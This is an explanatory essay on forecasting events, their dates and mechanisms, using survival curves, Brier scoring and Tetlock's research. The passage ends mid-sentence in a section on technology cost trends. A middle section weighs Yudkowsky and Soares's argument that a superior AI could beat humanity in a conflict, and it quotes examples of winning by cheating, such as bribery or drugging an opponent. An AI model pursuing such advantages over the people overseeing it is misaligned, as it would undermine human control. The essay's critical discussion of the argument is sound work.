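# Forecasting whether an event will happen, when, and how

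## Forecasts of whether, when and how

A forecast is a claim about the future made before anyone can check it. Weather services, insurers, investors, engineers and armies all make forecasts, and people in most of these fields say it is easier to predict that something will happen than when or how. They say this about stock market crashes, new machines, wars and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They may be honestly describing what they know, but they may also be making an excuse to avoid giving a date that could prove wrong.

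The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to a 1945 survey for the US Army Air Forces. It defines such forecasting as predicting the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of a useful machine, material, technique or process. The definition lists invention and timing separately, and a forecaster can get one right and the other badly wrong.

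### Three claims inside one forecast

Forecasts about a fifteen-year-old household water heater can address whether it will fail, when, and how. "It will fail" is an occurrence forecast, a claim that a defined event will happen, with or without a deadline. "It will fail within two winters" is a date forecast, which a careful plumber would give as a probability for each deadline, such as 20% by next spring and 45% by the spring after. "The tank will rust through" is a mechanism forecast, a claim about the route or cause. The plumber may be nearly sure that the heater will fail, unsure when, and fairly good at predicting the cause, since old tanks tend to fail the same way. The mechanism is therefore not always the hard part to forecast. Even the occurrence forecast can be wrong, because the owner may replace the heater before it fails.

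Arthur C. Clarke, later famous as a science-fiction writer, forecast whether, when and how communications satellites would come about. In *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter printed in the British radio magazine Wireless World in February 1945, he pointed out that a satellite at the right distance from the earth would circle it once in 24 hours and so stay above one spot. Three of them, evenly spaced, could relay television to the whole planet. Clarke put this "perhaps half a century ahead", or about 1995. He described the mechanism in a longer article in the magazine's October 1945 issue. He imagined a space station that rockets would supply piece by piece, with living quarters and laboratories for a crew, and suggested that mirrors might boil water to drive its generators.

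Syncom III, the first truly stationary satellite, was launched on 19 August 1964, as Wainscott recorded in *The Syncom III Launch*, a NASA report. (Syncom II had a 24-hour orbit the year before, but the orbit was tilted, so the satellite traced a figure eight in the sky.) Syncom III carried no crew, and nobody assembled it in orbit. Clarke correctly forecast that there would be a stationary satellite, but he was wrong about the crew. The signed error in his date, which is the actual year minus the forecast year, is 1964 − 1995 = −31 years. A negative error means that the event happened sooner than forecast.

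That figure depends on what counts as the event. Syncom III was a single relay, but Clarke forecast three covering the globe. Those came later, so using their date would make the error smaller. In the same letter, Clarke wrote that a small satellite carrying instruments would probably come within five or ten years. Sputnik flew in 1957, two years past the end of that range, for an error of +2. Clarke expected the instrument satellite too early and the relays too late, which fits Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

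### The curve and its ceiling

A single curve can represent both the forecast of whether an event will happen and the forecast of when. Let F(t) be the probability that the event has happened by time t. The curve starts at zero and never falls, because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. Its shape gives the date forecast. The statement "It will happen eventually" is only about the level the curve approaches after a very long time, which can be below 100%.

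Medical statisticians have worked with such curves for decades, because some patients relapse and others are cured. Sy and Taylor (2000), in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, separate incidence (whether the event can occur at all) from latency (when it will occur if it can). Their patients had tonsil cancer and were cured if radiation killed every cancer cell. If p is the share of patients who will ever relapse, the share still free of relapse falls at first and levels off at 1 − p. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, write the share who have relapsed by a given time as p multiplied by an ordinary curve that climbs to 100%.

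Suppose a forecaster thinks that some event has an 80% chance of ever happening and that, if it is coming, it comes at a steady rate of 0.05 a year. Then

F(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−0.05t)).

After 10 years the bracket equals 0.393, which gives a chance of about 31%. After 30 years it equals 0.777, which gives 62%. The chance stays below 80% no matter how much time passes. The exponential curve is a convenient choice here. If an event happens when a randomly drifting quantity first reaches some threshold, its timing follows a first-passage-time distribution instead.

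Even for this simple curve, "the median date" can mean two things. It can mean the date when the chance that the event has happened passes 50%, which is just before year 20, or the median date *assuming the event happens*, which is about year 14. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore quote dates about six years apart.

The yearly hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given year, given that it has not happened yet. To get it, take the rise in F over the year and divide by 1 − F at the year's start. In the first year the hazard is 3.9%, and then it drops:

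| Years elapsed | Chance that it has happened | If not, chance in the next year | If not, chance that it ever will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 31% | 3.5% | 71% |
| 30 | 62% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 60 | 76% | 0.8% | 17% |

The drop occurs because the event becomes less likely to be coming at all, while the rate for an event that is coming stays the same. There are two ways the event can fail to happen by year 30. Either it was never coming, which has a probability of 0.2, or it is coming but has not yet arrived, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.223, or about 0.18. The second makes up 47% of the total, so an event that has not happened by year 30 has a 47% chance of still being on its way. Sy and Taylor use the same fraction when fitting their model, to divide each patient whose outcome they do not know between the curable and the incurable.

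A forecaster who first gave an event an 80% chance of ever happening, and still gives it 80% after thirty years without it, now expects it to happen later than they originally did. There may be good reasons for this change, but the forecaster should state it.

In medicine, researchers learn where the ceiling on a curve of deaths lies by following many patients for a long time. Maller and colleagues reexamine data on 121 women with breast cancer whom the statistician J. W. Boag studied in 1949. The curve of deaths flattens near 70%, which suggests that about 30% were cured, with a 95% interval from 19% to 48%. Almost nobody died of the disease after month 90, though one woman did in month 121. The interval is wide even with that much data, and Maller and colleagues warn that a flat stretch can appear by chance when no one is cured. Sy and Taylor want biological reasons to believe that a cured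 group exists before anyone fits the model.

One-off events are much harder to forecast because there is only one history to observe. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a slower rate of 0.0378 a year gives 31% at year 10, the same as the curve above. At year 30 the curve above gives 62% and this one gives 68%, and they are far apart only after a century, at 79% and 98%. An observer could not tell from the first decade which curve is right, so confidence about whether such an event will eventually happen has to come from an argument about causes or from what happened in similar cases.

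### Scoring, and what escapes it

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or play the system. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, explains a common form of it. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event happening by a certain date scores 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't happen by then and 0.1² = 0.01 if it does. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's own version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), also adds the squared difference for the event's not happening, so it runs from 0 to 2 and the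 same miss scores 1.62. Forecasters minimise their expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

Without a deadline, a forecaster who said 90% still scores 0.01 if the event happens. As long as it has not happened, there is no outcome to put into the formula, so the forecaster never receives the 0.81.

Leaving out deadlines can make a forecaster's track record look much better than it would with them. Suppose someone makes ten undated forecasts, each at 90%, and four have come true after thirty years. Those four have an average Brier score of 0.01, where 0 is perfect, and the other six can't be scored because the events could still happen. If all ten had a thirty-year deadline, the average would be 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Time alone can't prove an undated forecast wrong, but another event can, as when someone predicts that a water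 heater will fail and it is scrapped while it still works.

The remedy takes the forecaster little extra work. Anyone who can draw the curve in the previous section can read probabilities from it, 31% by year 10 and 62% by year 30, and these can be scored. If the event has not happened by the end of year 30, the 62% forecast scores 0.39. A forecaster who does not know the date can still do this, because probabilities spread over many years still make up a forecast of the date.

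### Base rates, open cases and remembered successes

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in comparable cases. Brier illustrated its use with ten rain forecasts, over a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have done best to say 30% every time, scoring 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and the difference is evidence of skill. According to verification notes from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, Brier scores from different samples are not comparable, because the score depends partly on how variable the events are. This matters for the claim that "whether" is easier to forecast than "when", because someone who gives 95% to each of a set of events that happen 95% of the time will score below 0.05 on the common 0-to-1 scale while knowing nothing about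 any particular event.

Statisticians call a case censored when the event has not happened yet and they don't know whether it is late or will never happen. A patient who is still well when a study ends is a censored case, and so is a technology that was promised in 1960 and has not been built. Leaving such cases out of a review of old forecasts makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were, while counting them all as failures is unfair to forecasters who were right about the event but expected it too soon.

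Survivorship bias comes from judging forecasts by the successes people remember, after the failures have been forgotten. Admirers of Clarke's 1945 article cite it for the satellites, but near its end Clarke also thought it unlikely that the world would wait as much as twenty years for atomic-powered rockets able to reach even the remoter planets. By 1965 no such rocket had reached any planet. People can also remember failures selectively. The physicist Enrico Fermi is notorious for having doubted that a nuclear chain reaction was feasible. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that if Fermi gave it a 10% chance, this may just have been the one time in ten that such a prediction comes true, and that only an unbiased sample of his other predictions could show otherwise.

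### Three views of the claim

Some people think an outcome can often be predicted even when its date and route cannot. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write, "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", in a passage quoted in a *Book Review* of their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sceptics reply that forecasts without deadlines get undeserved credit. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal, raises a similar concern and recommends forecasting tournaments because long-term debates stall when nobody can reliably weigh the rival claims. Others hold that usable dates can be forecast wherever someone has measured a steady trend, such as Moore's law, the regular growth in computer processing power that the National Research Council gives as its example of trend extrapolation.

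They part on these questions:

- What sets the ceiling of the curve for an event with few precedents or none?
- Does ignorance of the route lower the chance of the outcome, or can the outcome be likely because so many routes lead to it?
- How far should a quiet decade reduce confidence that the event is coming?
- Does a steady trend fix a date tightly enough to act on, and does anyone know which level of the trend counts as the event?
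- Which old forecasts belong in the record, and how should a reviewer count those still open?
- If two events are in a race, does knowing that one of them will come eventually help anyone to say which comes first?

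## The view that outcomes can be called when dates and routes cannot

Yudkowsky and Soares divide forecasts into easy calls, which someone with the right knowledge can make with confidence, and hard calls, which nobody can make reliably. They count most forecasts of dates as hard, but they count one kind of forecast about whether something will happen as easy. When something looks possible under the laws of physics, they write in a passage that *Book Review* quotes, "eventually someone will go do it".

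Their main historical example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, points out that Szilard could not have said in the letter that the first weapon would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been useful. He knew that the weapon was possible and would matter, but he could not work out from this when it would be ready.

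The example shows that a person can correctly predict an event with no idea when it will happen. It can't show how often such predictions are right, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose it knowing the outcome. The prediction also wasn't easy for every expert, as Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction show.

According to the same page, Wilbur Wright, in a dejected moment in 1901, expected powered flight to take a thousand years. In 1903, a mocking article in the New York Times put it at one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later. The article's writer had allowed that mathematicians and mechanics might eventually produce a machine that really flew, so the forecast was roughly right that flight would happen, although its timing was off by at least a million years.

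An outcome can be easy to predict even when its details are not. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the book's examples of a lottery ticket and an ice cube in hot water. Nobody knows which numbers will come up or where each water molecule will go, but the ticket will almost certainly lose and the ice will melt. Quirk likes the distinction but complains that the ice cube example suggests the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares do admit that easy predictions can fail, and cite Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

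The lottery and ice forecasts are safe because the predicted outcome covers nearly all the possibilities. Almost every ticket loses, and almost every arrangement of the molecules is liquid. Chess is different. A player who moves at random will hardly ever beat a good opponent, so we can be confident that a champion will win only if we know something about the champion.

### Knowing the end without the moves

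In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained what someone knows when they can predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it. Suppose a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. The watcher can guess the next move only by looking for the best one they can find, so they make the same guess whichever of the two is moving. Believing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change these guesses, only how much probability the watcher gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

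Yudkowsky and Soares now use the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page on the book's website, explains that a weaker player can't predict all its moves, because anyone who could would be able to play as well as it does by making them. The weaker player can still easily predict that Stockfish will win, because it is so much stronger.

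The essay's other example is a visitor to a strange city whose friend is driving them to the airport. The visitor can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend lived across town. They need to know only that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a drive and knows the city. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a coin that turns over once a minute. It is easy to work out which face will show after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn, but the same rule also gives the face after 37 minutes, whereas the visitor can predict only the destination.

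The argument can be set out as three premises:

1. The observer knows what the agent is steering toward.
2. The agent is capable enough to get there.
3. Many routes lead there, so a blocked route does not stop the agent.

If all three hold, the agent will probably arrive, by a route the observer can't name.

Having many routes can make an outcome likely even when each route is unlikely. Quirk notes that readers of the book may focus on how implausible one scenario is and forget that only one of many has to work. If ten routes each have a 20% chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If all ten are unlikely because they depend on the same bridge being open, the chance is still only about 20%. A long list of routes is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked what they have in common.

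The idea is much older than chess programs. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

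James's comparison helps answer an objection from a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, who noted that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though gravity isn't intelligent. But a pinball that lands on a ledge stays there, and, as another commenter pointed out, water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A driver, by contrast, will go the wrong way for a mile to get round a closed road.

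A third commenter saw nothing strange in this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather. On this account, Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters lets us predict that he will win, even though we know almost nothing about how he does it. That seems right, and it means that the premise about capability rests on ordinary evidence, such as Stockfish's enormous record of games. An agent that nobody has yet built has no such record, so the case for its capability has to come from somewhere else.

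### Why the result can be surer than the moves

A forecaster can be surer of a result than of the moves that produce it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains how. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor once rejected a story about a superhuman mind, saying that nobody could write it.

Suppose an observer watches Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, and before each of its moves writes down a probability for every legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. In any position, the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

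The two expectations can be far apart. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the observer unknowingly puts 5% of the probability at each turn on losing blunders. Over forty moves, RandomBlue has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87% chance of making at least one. Deep Blue looks ahead and makes hardly any. The observer can't tell which moves are blunders, but does know that Deep Blue chooses its moves by where they lead, which the list of probabilities leaves out.

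The rules of chess are fully known, so an observer with unlimited computing power could trace the consequences of every move and would not need a separate belief about who is stronger. People can't do this, so knowing that a player is strong gives them information that their guesses about the player's moves do not contain.

An observer should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the observer's favourite and should be expected to win more easily, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by the random draw. Professional Go players had to interpret surprising moves by AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, they thought it was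 making mistakes when it was not.

Someone who reads surprises this way but wrongly believes that a player is brilliant will mistake its blunders for deep moves, and will grow more confident as its position gets worse. In chess the error can't last long, because the game ends and somebody loses.

### Four conditions

The chess and airport examples make the argument look more general than it is, because they meet four conditions that other cases often fail.

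Forecasting an outcome this way requires something that keeps pushing toward it. The friend has to keep wanting to reach the airport, and Kasparov has to keep trying to win. With a new technology, people have to keep working on it and someone has to keep paying them. A forecast that "eventually someone will go do it" assumes that the work and funding will continue.

There must also be many substitute routes. If the airport is on an island with one bridge, the visitor should be no more confident of arriving than of finding the bridge open.

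The end state must be irreversible. Checkmate ends a chess game, and nobody can undo a first atomic test. A lead can be lost, so "this firm will at some point be the largest" is a much safer forecast than "this firm will be the largest in 2060".

Finally, an outcome is predictable only if nobody else reacts effectively. Mr. G answers each of Kasparov's moves, but not well enough to avoid losing. In Quirk's example, the reaction may have been good enough. Many people expected nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades, and Quirk thinks they were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's "ability to decide not to die".

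Even when all four conditions hold, we can't infer a date from them alone. The visitor can estimate when they will reach the airport only because they know how long such drives take.

### Does it work away from the board?

Critics object that chess suits the argument unusually well, because the rules are fixed, everyone knows what each player wants, and the game has to end. None of this is guaranteed in the real world, where Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to AI systems, including in a conflict with humanity.

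In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), argues that Go is too small to contain the computers that play it, so a Go program can ignore other computers except as the source of its opponent's moves. In the real world, a system has to deal with other computers with plenty of processing power that may be modeling it in return.

Small handicaps might also matter more than intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* suggests that great human players with a thirty-second head start would probably beat a superintelligence consistently at a strategy game. A commenter under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who had enough extra stones. The post itself argues that chaos limits skill, because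 nobody can plan well in a system whose behaviour they can't predict.

People who hold this view have a good answer to the argument from chaos. Professional pinball players rarely need to predict a long series of bounces, because they keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it safely. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument would also imply, wrongly, that humans can't plan.

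On fixed rules, they answer that open settings give a capable agent more ways to win. *Real is rich*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists things a player could do in a real game of chess that the rules leave out, such as bribing the referees, drugging the opponent or switching pieces when the opponent isn't looking. A companion entry, *rich domain*, calls a setting rich if people can't search all its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given goal is out of reach. Noughts and crosses is not rich, since a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The real world is at the richest end of the scale.

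Skill at chess alone would not help with any of those tricks. But Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about general intelligence, which they define, as quoted in *Book Review*, by the range of domains in which an agent can predict and steer. By that definition, a general agent can use its abilities outside a game, though whether anyone will build one is a separate question. It need not be better than people at everything to beat them. Stockfish beats people even though, as *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* explains, its developers have not thought it worth fixing its trouble with fortresses, rare positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely.

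An agent's goal may be harder to know in the real world than in chess, but Arbital argues that an observer can sometimes make predictions without knowing it. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals may need many of the same things to reach them. This argument supports forecasts of what an agent will try to acquire better than forecasts of where it will end up.

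The reply is weaker when the outcome depends on opponents. One objection, from an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, is that humans in a real conflict, unlike humans at a chessboard, would use every tool they have. An open setting gives both sides more routes, which makes the condition about substitute routes easier to meet and the condition about other people's reactions harder to meet. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the capability gap and on who starts with more resources. The chess examples can't show which is larger, because both players start with the same pieces.

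The reply also gives no point at which the forecast can be judged. If Kasparov loses to Mr. G, everyone knows the same evening that the forecast was wrong. Someone who forecasts that a capable agent will eventually succeed in the open world can always answer a failure by saying that the agent needs more time.

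## The view that undated forecasts get credit they have not earned

Forecasters have long defended their forecasts by saying that the event only needs more time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock often heard this defence in a long study of political experts, in which he collected their forecasts and later asked them about the ones that had failed. Sceptics of undated forecasts rely on those experts' answers, and on evidence that listeners give vague or repeated warnings more credit than they deserve.

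### "Off on timing"

Tetlock published the study as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). It covers about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries. In a typical question, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has reviewed research on long-range forecasting, experts predicted whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. The answers covered every possibility without overlapping, so Tetlock could tell who was wrong and compare the experts with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

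Experts often argued that their wrong forecasts had not really been wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two classic defences, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually, and calls the second "off-on-timing". The economist Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, adds that some experts claimed to have made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry.

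Someone who forecast in the early 1990s that Quebec would leave Canada by 1995 could have defended the forecast in two ways after it failed. They could have said that secession had almost happened, which was fair, because Quebec's voters rejected independence that year by about one percentage point. They could also have said that it was still coming, and nobody could have refuted that in 1996, or in 2022, when Quebec was still part of Canada.

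In Collins's account, the defences came mostly from the experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea and like definite answers. Hedgehogs also forecast worse than foxes, who draw on many ideas. If the defences were sound, hedgehogs should have caught up with foxes once Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for those defences. He tried several adjustments for near misses and for erring on the safe side, and none of them closed the gap. These adjustments are a weaker test of the timing defence, because the only way to allow fully for an event that may be late is to keep waiting to see whether it happens.

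The experts also applied the defences unevenly. They asked for leniency when their own forecast had narrowly failed, but almost none asked for it on behalf of others who had forecast something that did not happen.

Undated forecasts also look better because listeners tend to remember the events that confirm them. *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) reports four experiments on what people remember about an expectation. People who did not know when the relevant events would occur remembered the events that confirmed the expectation better than those that didn't, while people who knew had a more balanced memory. In the fourth experiment, people with no set time also spent longer thinking about the confirming events, which may explain the difference. Someone whose horoscope predicts an important meeting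 "soon" will think of the horoscope when such a meeting takes place, but if no meeting happens, there is no particular day that would remind them of it.

### What readers understand by "likely"

Vague wording can make a forecast hard to prove wrong even when it has a deadline. In 1951, an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about a 65% chance. According to Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, Kent then asked colleagues on the board what they thought it meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

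A forecaster can benefit from a warning vague enough to be read as either 20% or 80%. If the attack comes, people remember the warning as an 80% forecast. If it doesn't, the forecaster can say it was only a possibility, perhaps 20%. Both readings give a Brier score of 0.04, while an honest forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the attack came.

Professionals disagree about the meaning of terms they use in their own work. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts, and the professionals who issue them, how likely someone was to trigger an avalanche at each official danger level. The answers varied widely in both groups. People also gave different numbers for words such as "likely" depending on whether they were asked for a percentage or a frequency.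 Context may matter too, since a skier who hears that a slope has a 10% chance of avalanching does not, for practical purposes, think of an avalanche as unlikely.

Some evidence points the other way. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a systematic review of studies with patients and health workers, found that a few words have fairly stable meanings, with "likely" averaging about 70% and "possible" about 40%. But an average can be stable while individual readers disagree. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that "possible" has the widest spread of any common probability word, with some readers putting it near zero and others near 50%, so the 40% average may describe few of them.

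Publishing a table that defines probability words helps only a little. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews research on the probability words used by the UN's climate panel. People's interpretations often differed from the panel's official definitions, and giving them the conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch. Stating the probability as a number in the sentence itself avoids the problem.

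### Warning every year

Suppose a certain kind of crisis has a 10% chance of starting in any given year, whatever happened in the years before. A commentator who knows nothing about crises warns every January that one will start that year. The chance that twenty warnings in a row are wrong is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the commentator has about an 88% chance of being right at least once in twenty years. Over ten years, the chance is about 65%.

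If an event has a chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) apply this formula to a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war and get 63.4% over a century. They note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and that some in effect average the years and answer 1%. Someone who makes this mistake about the crises will think the commentator had about a 10% chance of ever being right, and will be far too impressed by a success.

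A success is not evidence of the commentator's skill, because the warning was the same in good years and bad. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of ten and each warning meant 90%. If every year is scored, the commentator's expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73. Someone who said 10% every year would expect a better score, 0.09, without knowing any more about when the crisis would come.

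A crowd of commentators can produce the same effect without anyone repeating a warning. If twenty of them each pick a different year out of the next twenty, and a crisis comes in that period, one of them will have named the year of the first crisis. That person may become famous for it. The economist Eugene Fama has made a similar complaint about people who get credit for calling stock market bubbles.

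The 88% figure is right only if the yearly chance really is 10%. Suppose instead that the crisis is equally likely to be impossible or to have a 20% chance of happening each year. The chance for the first year is still 10%, but the chance of at least one crisis in twenty years is only 49%. Because a predicted event may be impossible, the arithmetic does not support the claim that everything people keep predicting must eventually happen.

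### How to write a forecast that can fail

Sceptics want forecasters to give deadlines and to say exactly what would count as the event. A deadline alone does not make a forecast checkable. Open Philanthropy looked for old long-range forecasts to check and found many that nobody could grade, including one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It gave dates but did not define how accurate "reliable" was. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would be at 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against the actual figure of about 370.

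Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test". A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will North Korea go nuclear?" fails because it might refer to a secret device, a test or an announcement. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to declare officially that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. Each expert gave the probability of this happening within 5, 10 and 25 years, which gives three points on that expert's curve. Tetlock reminded them in the instructions that the probabilities could never fall as the period grew longer.

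The forecasts then need a benchmark. In the 25-year nuclear questions, the event happened in 5 of 42 cases (12%). Someone who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could have answered 0% every time and had a Brier score of 0.12, about half the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore also compared the experts' forecasts with one that always gave the base rate. This is a demanding standard, because nobody in 1988 could have known what that rate would be.

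The outcome of a single forecast, even a precise one, is weak evidence of the forecaster's judgment, as with Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses, perhaps only through bad luck.

There is some evidence that keeping score makes people more careful. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored starting in 2011, with more than 200 questions and public winners and losers. Forecasters on the winning team showed little overconfidence, similar to weather forecasters. But many of them had training, and Open Philanthropy notes that most of the team's forecasts covered only the next one to six months. Someone making 25-year forecasts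 would wait most of a career for the same feedback.

### When an undated forecast is worth something

The best reply to the sceptics is that people sometimes know what will happen without knowing when, and that forcing them to name a date would hide what they know. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues themselves give the example of structural engineers, who can't predict exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the hill's steepness, the foundation's depth and the soil type. The engineers' warning is informative because they would not give it about a house on flat ground.

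This suggests asking forecasters which similar events they do *not* expect. The nuclear specialists gave higher probabilities than other experts to the countries that later tested weapons and lower ones to those that didn't. Their average Brier score was also better, at 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists on border changes and secession had no such advantage. The samples were small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, but the contrast between the two fields makes sense if a weapons programme leaves more evidence of what a country can do than a border dispute does.

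An undated claim can also imply things that people can check long before the event. The claim that uranium could sustain a chain reaction had no date, but it implied that a splitting uranium nucleus would release more than one new neutron on average. Szilard and other physicists tested this in 1939, six years before the first bomb. Forecasts based on incentives allow similar checks. If a forecaster expects a machine to be built because it would be profitable, and firms then find that it would lose money, the forecast has lost its basis.

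The economist John Cochrane offers another defence of forecasters in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011). He argues that economies and financial markets are often inherently unforecastable, so missing a crash does not show that a forecaster is incompetent. This defence is good only if the forecaster said beforehand that the date was unknowable, rather than discovering it after the deadline had passed. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts began the study confident in their abilities and ended it sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

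Forecasters who say they were "right but early" are sometimes correct. Anyone who predicted in 1988 that North Korea would test a nuclear weapon within ten years was wrong, but the country did test one in 2006. Someone who had predicted the same of Libya could also have claimed in 1998 to be early, since Libya had a weapons programme too, but it gave the programme up in 2003. Readers could have told the two cases apart in 1998 only if each forecaster had written down in 1988 what they expected to see by 1998 if a test was late but still coming, such as enough plutonium for a weapon. The forecasters would also have needed to say what would show that a test was not coming, such as a government letting inspectors take its equipment away.

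A forecaster can also work out in advance how much a missed deadline should lower confidence in a theory. Suppose one theory gives an event a 60% chance of happening within ten years, a rival gives it 5%, and an onlooker thinks the theories equally likely. The first theory then gives a 40% chance that ten years will pass without the event, and the rival gives 95%. If that happens, the onlooker should lower the first theory's probability from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30%. The theory is less likely but still plausible, so the defence that it was "right but early" is worth considering. If the theory had instead given the event a 95% chance within ten years, its probability should fall to 5%.

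Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far they should have, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes surprised by a result in *Expert Political Judgment* moved about 59% as far as they should have, and hedgehogs about 19%. In the example above, a typical fox would go from 50% to 38% and a typical hedgehog only to 46%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction, becoming more confident in a theory after its forecast had failed.

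## The view that measured trends give usable dates

Forecasters can more easily name a date, and notice when it is wrong, if someone has been measuring the rate of change. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013. At that rate it halves about every seven years, so estimating when modules will be cheap enough for some purpose requires only the current price, the target price and the rate. Defenders of trend extrapolation can think that many dates can be forecast this way while agreeing that nobody in 1939 could have dated the first atomic bomb, because there were no measurements to extend.

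### How far ahead a trend holds

Trends can stop or change speed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much this affects forecasts. They collected past costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast later costs by extending the average rate of change over just the six years of costs up to then. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

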